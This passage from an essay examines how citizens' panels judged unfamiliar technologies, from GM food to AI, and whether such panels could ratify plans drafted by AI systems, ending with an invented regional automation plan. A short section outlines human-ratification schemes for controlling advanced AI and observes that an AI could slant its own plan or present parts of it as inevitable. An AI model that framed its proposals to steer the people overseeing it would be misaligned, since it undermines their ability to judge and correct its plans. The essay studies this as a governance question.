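| England, modified food, 2003 | No evidence | Kept sale and planting apart | No evidence | Agreed on planting, split on sale | No evidence |
| United States, human enhancement, 2008 | Quiz scores rose, mostly on definitions | No link found between knowledge and opinion | No evidence | Close, but all six panels shared a briefing | No evidence |
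| Britain, synthetic biology, 2010 | No evidence | Good on motives and control | No evidence | Close to DEEPEN, which shared some researchers | No evidence |
| Britain, geoengineering, 2010–25 | Some confusion about what the methods do | Kept tests and deployment apart, but set some impossible conditions | Surveys only | Three dialogues agreed; other groups were more sceptical | No evidence |
| Australia and Britain, genome editing, 2021–22 | No evidence | Good on discrimination and access | No evidence | Similar conditions, different urgency | No evidence |
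| Several countries, AI, 2019–25 | Learned about bias in one poll | Good on when explanations matter | No evidence | Split on human-like agents | No evidence |

Most panels gave conditional approval, whether the subject was maize or chatbots. They wanted somebody independent to check the technology, and they distrusted assurances from people selling it. This consistency is a little suspicious, since a panel could give the same answer about anything, but the details usually fitted the subject. A panel on maize wanted antibiotic marker genes banned, for example, and the British jurors who considered AI in 2019 wanted different rules for diagnosing strokes and hiring staff.

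Panels gave their most usable advice about things that already existed. The 1999 Australian panel could object to a specific labelling exemption for vegetable oil because companies were already selling it. It is hard to write good conditions for a technology that has not yet gone wrong anywhere, and people judging geoengineering asked for things no government could deliver, such as a guarantee that no region would suffer.

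The scope of the question seems to have mattered too. People who judged the SPICE balloon test were more permissive than those who had to imagine life in a geoengineered world, though the methods also differed in other ways. The Swiss assembly had little specific to say about an "all-AI" world but said a good deal about current policy.

The panels that contributed most directly to a decision, in Denmark in 1987 and in the SPICE review, considered fairly narrow questions that someone was about to decide anyway. A panel on an AI-proposed future would have to judge an imagined technology and a whole society, and its approval might set the plan in motion. No panel in the table has faced all of these conditions together.

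### How old verdicts have aged

New Zealand is one of the few places where lay people have formally reconsidered their own conclusions. In August 1996 a panel of 16, picked from 232 volunteers, reported on plant biotechnology. When public concern about genetically modified food grew, the organisers traced 14 of the panellists, who met again in May 1999. The panel's report, Talking Technology, marks the 1999 additions with asterisks.

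The panelists' view of the science changed little between 1996 and 1999, but they lost confidence in the safeguards. They still thought genetic modification was no more harmful to plant diversity than traditional breeding, although they now wanted more effort to protect that diversity. In 1996 they had praised New Zealand's conservative approach and expected voluntary codes and a new law to work if somebody enforced them. By 1999 they thought the approach had been less conservative than it seemed, the codes were weaker than necessary, and no agency was able to enforce the law. They also doubted that regulators properly checked the information that companies supplied. They asked for lay people to take part in regulators' decisions and for producers to pay for a compensation fund.

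Ecoglobe's *Lay Forum on Genetically Engineered Foods* (1999) reports that two panelists said that three years earlier they had believed much of what the authorities and industry told them. Ecoglobe, which opposed genetic engineering, called the new findings a vote of no confidence, but also noted that the panel had largely copied its draft conclusions from 1996 and that their positive tone did not fit that description. The panel's views had changed, but more narrowly than campaigners suggested. The change was reasonable because in 1996 the panelists had approved safeguards that nobody had yet seen in operation.

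Norway's organisers invited their 1996 panel back in November 2000. Bioteknologinemnda (2000), the national biotechnology advisory board, had announced that the central question would be whether Norway should support a time-limited moratorium on marketing genetically modified products. According to Participedia's *Norwegian Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020), the panel wanted to keep the moratorium until people knew more about long-term effects, countries had coordinated their rules, and controls and traceability were stronger.

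The evidence on whether the Norwegian panel was right to wait is mixed. In its 1996 report, published by the National Committees for Research Ethics, the panel thought genetically modified food was unlikely to harm the body, apart from possible effects of antibiotic marker genes. Large scientific reviews have since found no sign that approved modified foods are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones, so the delay probably did little to prevent illness. But the panel's main reason for waiting was that Norway did not need the food, and later health studies cannot refute that.

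Norwegian policy stayed close to the panel's advice. The Research Council of Norway reported that in 2017 parliament confirmed that the country must keep a restrictive policy, and that a royal decree banned one modified maize and three types of oilseed rape from industrial processing and feed. The panel had also wanted politicians to uphold the legal tests of social justification and sustainable development. Myskja and Myhr (2020) say the law still requires an assessment of sustainability, ethics and effects on society.

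In December 2018 the advisory board, which had helped organise the panel, recommended looser rules for gene-edited organisms with small changes and no genes from other species. According to the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters (DNVA 2023), the board's reasons were that knowledge had improved a great deal, the available techniques were more varied, and society had a greater need for innovation. Better knowledge was one of the panel's conditions for lifting the moratorium. But the claim about need conflicts with the panel's original judgment, unless Norway's needs had changed.

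None of this is endorsement by people who have lived with the outcome. The two panels reconsidered after three or four years, and the Norwegians had little genetically modified food to live with. A policy can also last for twenty years because farmers or politicians like it. No one seems to have published a study of what panelists from the 1990s now think of their verdicts.

### The dispute over imagined technologies

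Some philosophers think it is a mistake to debate distant technologies at all. The German philosopher Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised arguments that begin with a remote possibility and end with a duty to act. One of his examples runs roughly like this:

1. Medical research might one day stop people from ageing.
2. If doctors could do that, withholding the treatment might be like letting someone die.
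3. So anyone who questions the research now is complicit in people's deaths.

The conclusion drops the "if", so people who accept it have begun to treat a possible treatment as one that is on its way. Opponents of a technology can make the same mistake, because arguing about whether to ban immortality also makes immortality seem likely. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first examined the evidence for the trend and then discussed what to do.

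Nordmann also questions what standard people today could use to judge a technology that would change human beings themselves. They might appeal to a fixed human nature, which probably does not exist, or to present habits, which the technology would make obsolete. They might claim to know what is good for their descendants, or leave the judgment to future people. He finds all four options untenable and would ask instead why anyone should accept a particular promise now, which people can answer from their present position.

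Attention is limited as well. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, complained that ethicists discussed devices that read thoughts while neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can alter their moods and even their personalities. They warned that social scientists sometimes show the public dramatic visions to get interesting responses. Present concerns can be neglected as a result, as when moderators at the American forum of 2008 turned away questions about nanomaterials already on sale. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann has also said that a citizen is "overtaxed" by having to prepare for everything that the laws of nature do not forbid.

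Some of the futures that Nordmann dismissed as incredible now seem more plausible. One was human-level artificial intelligence within 50 years, and he criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for taking the possibility seriously. Few people who follow AI would call it incredible in 2026. He also mocked a workshop that extrapolated from early brain implants to communication at the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 Stanford researchers reported an implant that let a woman with paralysis communicate at 62 words a minute, which is less than half the speed of ordinary conversation but far faster than the five letters a minute of 2006. The enthusiasts were too optimistic about the date, as they had been about gene therapy, but Nordmann was too confident that early implants could not lead to much faster ones.

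Nordmann and Rip quote the editors of a book on nanoethics, who replied that disruptive possibilities deserve attention even when they are remote. Suppose a month of public debate would prevent 5 units of harm if spent on existing devices, and might prevent 100 if spent on a future device, but only if somebody eventually builds it. The future device deserves the month only if its chance of being built is above 5 per cent. Both sides could accept this reasoning and still disagree about that chance, or about whether early debate would prevent any harm. It might not, because at the research stage nobody may yet know what devices will result (Brey 2012).

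A more useful reply is to examine the vision itself. Grunwald, a German philosopher who has long worked in technology assessment, agrees that speculation about remote futures is not applied ethics, but thinks philosophers should still explore the visions. They can clarify the concepts and separate what people know from what they assume or hope. This meets much of Nordmann's complaint, because the vision is still treated as hypothetical. The Danish gene therapy panel of 1995 could have benefited from such help.

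Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defends speculation for other reasons. It can bring out values that people might otherwise ignore, raise questions that would otherwise go unasked and suggest new ways to frame an issue. The British genome editing jurors who wondered whether a rare disease would lose its research funding were speculating in this sense. They could ask this without knowing when embryo editing would arrive, and the question is also relevant to patients today.

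### AI systems that draft plans for approval

A plan is different from a prediction, because people can stop it. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on this. In a 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom listed "ratification" among the choices facing designers, meaning whether people should review an AI system's plans before it acts on them, and how. In 2023 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work between separate systems. In outline, such an arrangement would work as follows:

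1. People state their goals and any limits.
2. AI systems draft rival plans and forecast the results.
3. Other AI systems look for flaws.
4. People accept a plan, reject it or send it back.
5. AI systems carry out the accepted plan in limited steps, while people monitor the results.

Lay deliberation is attractive because people may be able to judge a plan they could never have written, much as a diner can judge a meal without knowing how to cook. But the diner tastes the meal first, while people who accept a plan for society have only read a description of it, written in this case by the AI that proposed it.

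Nordmann's objection, that discussing a distant fantasy lends it credibility, applies less when panelists discuss a plan that somebody is proposing to carry out. The objection becomes stronger again if the AI system presents part of its plan, such as the end of paid work, as inevitable.

### Which conditions would still hold

The case for giving such a panel's verdict the same weight as those of earlier panels has four steps:

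1. Earlier panels judged unfamiliar technologies well enough to deserve a hearing.
2. They had help from independent experts who understood the technology and from witnesses with opposed interests, and they had months to consider one technology at a time.
3. A panel on an AI-proposed future could have the same help.
4. So its verdict would deserve the same weight.

The record supports the opening claim as it applies to reasons and conditions, but not to predictions. Nobody has run matched panels with and without each kind of help, so it is uncertain how much each kind mattered. The main problem, though, is the assumption that the help would be available again.

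Independent experts would be the hardest to replace. In the German assessment, geneticists on both sides understood plants well enough to work through their dispute. If a plan is beyond human expertise, neither side has such experts. Human specialists could check its parts, but that gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose a plan has 12 parts and specialists are 95 per cent sure that each is sound. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 12 are sound is about 54 per cent (0.95¹²), and even sound parts may not work together. Some parts may come with a mathematical proof that a computer can check, even if no human could have found it, but there is no comparable check on a forecast that people will be content.

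Opposed witnesses would be easier to find. A trade union doesn't need to understand how an AI system planned the economy to tell a panel what its members would lose, and a tenants' association can say what it thinks of a machine that allocates flats. But these groups can speak only about effects they have noticed, and a clever plan might compensate every organised group while harming people who have no organisation, most obviously children and people not yet born.

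How long deliberation takes is partly a matter of choice, but even the hurried French conference of 1998 took six months to organise. If an AI system drafted a plan every week and each panel took six months, 26 panels would have to run at once. At 15 people each, they would need 390 people, which most countries could manage. Finding enough good witnesses would be harder, and a plan approved by one panel could change the question another was still considering.

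A panel would find it almost impossible to consider one technology at a time if a plan covered work, housing, health care and government together. A plan with 12 parts has 66 pairs of parts, and any pair might interact. The German organisers thought it too much work even to compare ways of controlling weeds. A panel could break the plan up and consider the parts in turn, but then it might approve 12 reasonable changes without deciding whether it wanted the society they produced.

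The argument therefore supports giving some weight to a panel's view of a plan's aims and terms, but it gives no reason to treat the panel's approval as evidence that the plan will work.

### One plan before a panel

In an invented case, an AI system proposes a 20-year plan for a region of 300,000 people. Machines would take over nearly all paid work within ten years. A fund that owned the machines would pay every adult €2,500 a month after tax, and the AI system would allocate housing and health care. The system forecasts that 90 per cent of residents will be satisfied with their lives, compared with 70 per cent now. Forty residents, chosen by lot, have six months to consider the plan.

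The panelists could begin by questioning the plan's purpose. The plan treats work itself as the problem, but many panelists might say that they mind low pay, long hours or bad managers, and would quite like to keep the job. They could then ask for an alternative plan with a three-day week. Panelists are well placed to judge this, since most have worked and all know what they would like to change about their lives. Even if the AI system could forecast better than they can, that would not entitle it to overrule them.

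They would want to know who appoints the fund's board, who can change the AI system's instructions, and what happens if the board and the system disagree. If they found that the system's developer would choose most of the board, they could see why that is a bad idea without understanding the software, and they could insist on elections and an independent auditor.

Judging distribution requires some arithmetic but little technical knowledge. A cleaner who now takes home €1,800 a month would gain €700, while a nurse on €3,300 would lose €800. A couple who own their home might lose it to the allocation system, or keep it and be much richer than their neighbours. The panel could decide whether these differences are fair, but it would have to rely on somebody else's estimate of whether the fund could keep paying.

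Exit deserves the most time. A right to keep working would mean little once the workplaces had closed, and a region that had trained no nurses for ten years could not easily go back. Suppose the plan would bring a gain of 10 if it worked and a loss of 40 if it failed. The panel should accept it only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent (40/(10 + 40)). If the region could abandon the plan early and limit the loss to 10, a chance above 50 per cent would be enough. The panel still would not know the chance, but a good exit would reduce the harm if it chose wrongly. The AI system's promise that exit will cause little loss is also a forecast, so the panelists should ask for practice runs. For example, people could run the hospitals and housing offices without the system for one month a year.

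The panel could not judge whether the forecast of 90 per cent is true. An excellent record of predicting next year's electricity demand would be little evidence that the AI system can predict happiness in 20 years among people who have never had jobs. The panel could ask what data the forecast is based on and learn that all of it comes from societies where most adults work. That would give them good reason to doubt the forecast, but they still would not know the right figure. Even if the forecast came true, satisfaction might have risen because people had stopped wanting things the plan could not provide.

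The panelists also could not know what living in the result would be like, because nobody could describe a region where hardly anyone has a job. They could hear from retired people, the long-term unemployed and people who had inherited money, who all know something about life without a job. But the retired usually had a career first, and all three groups live among people who work, which affects how they see themselves and how they spend their weekdays.

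A sensible panel might reject the full plan but allow a trial in a district of 5,000 volunteers. Their old jobs would be held open for five years, and an elected board would control the money. A new panel that included some of the district's residents would then review the results. As the New Zealanders found in 1999, people can judge safeguards much better after watching them operate. The trial would still leave a good deal unknown, because its residents would have friends with jobs a few streets away. The new panel should also hear from people who moved out, since those who disliked the arrangement most would be the most likely to have left.
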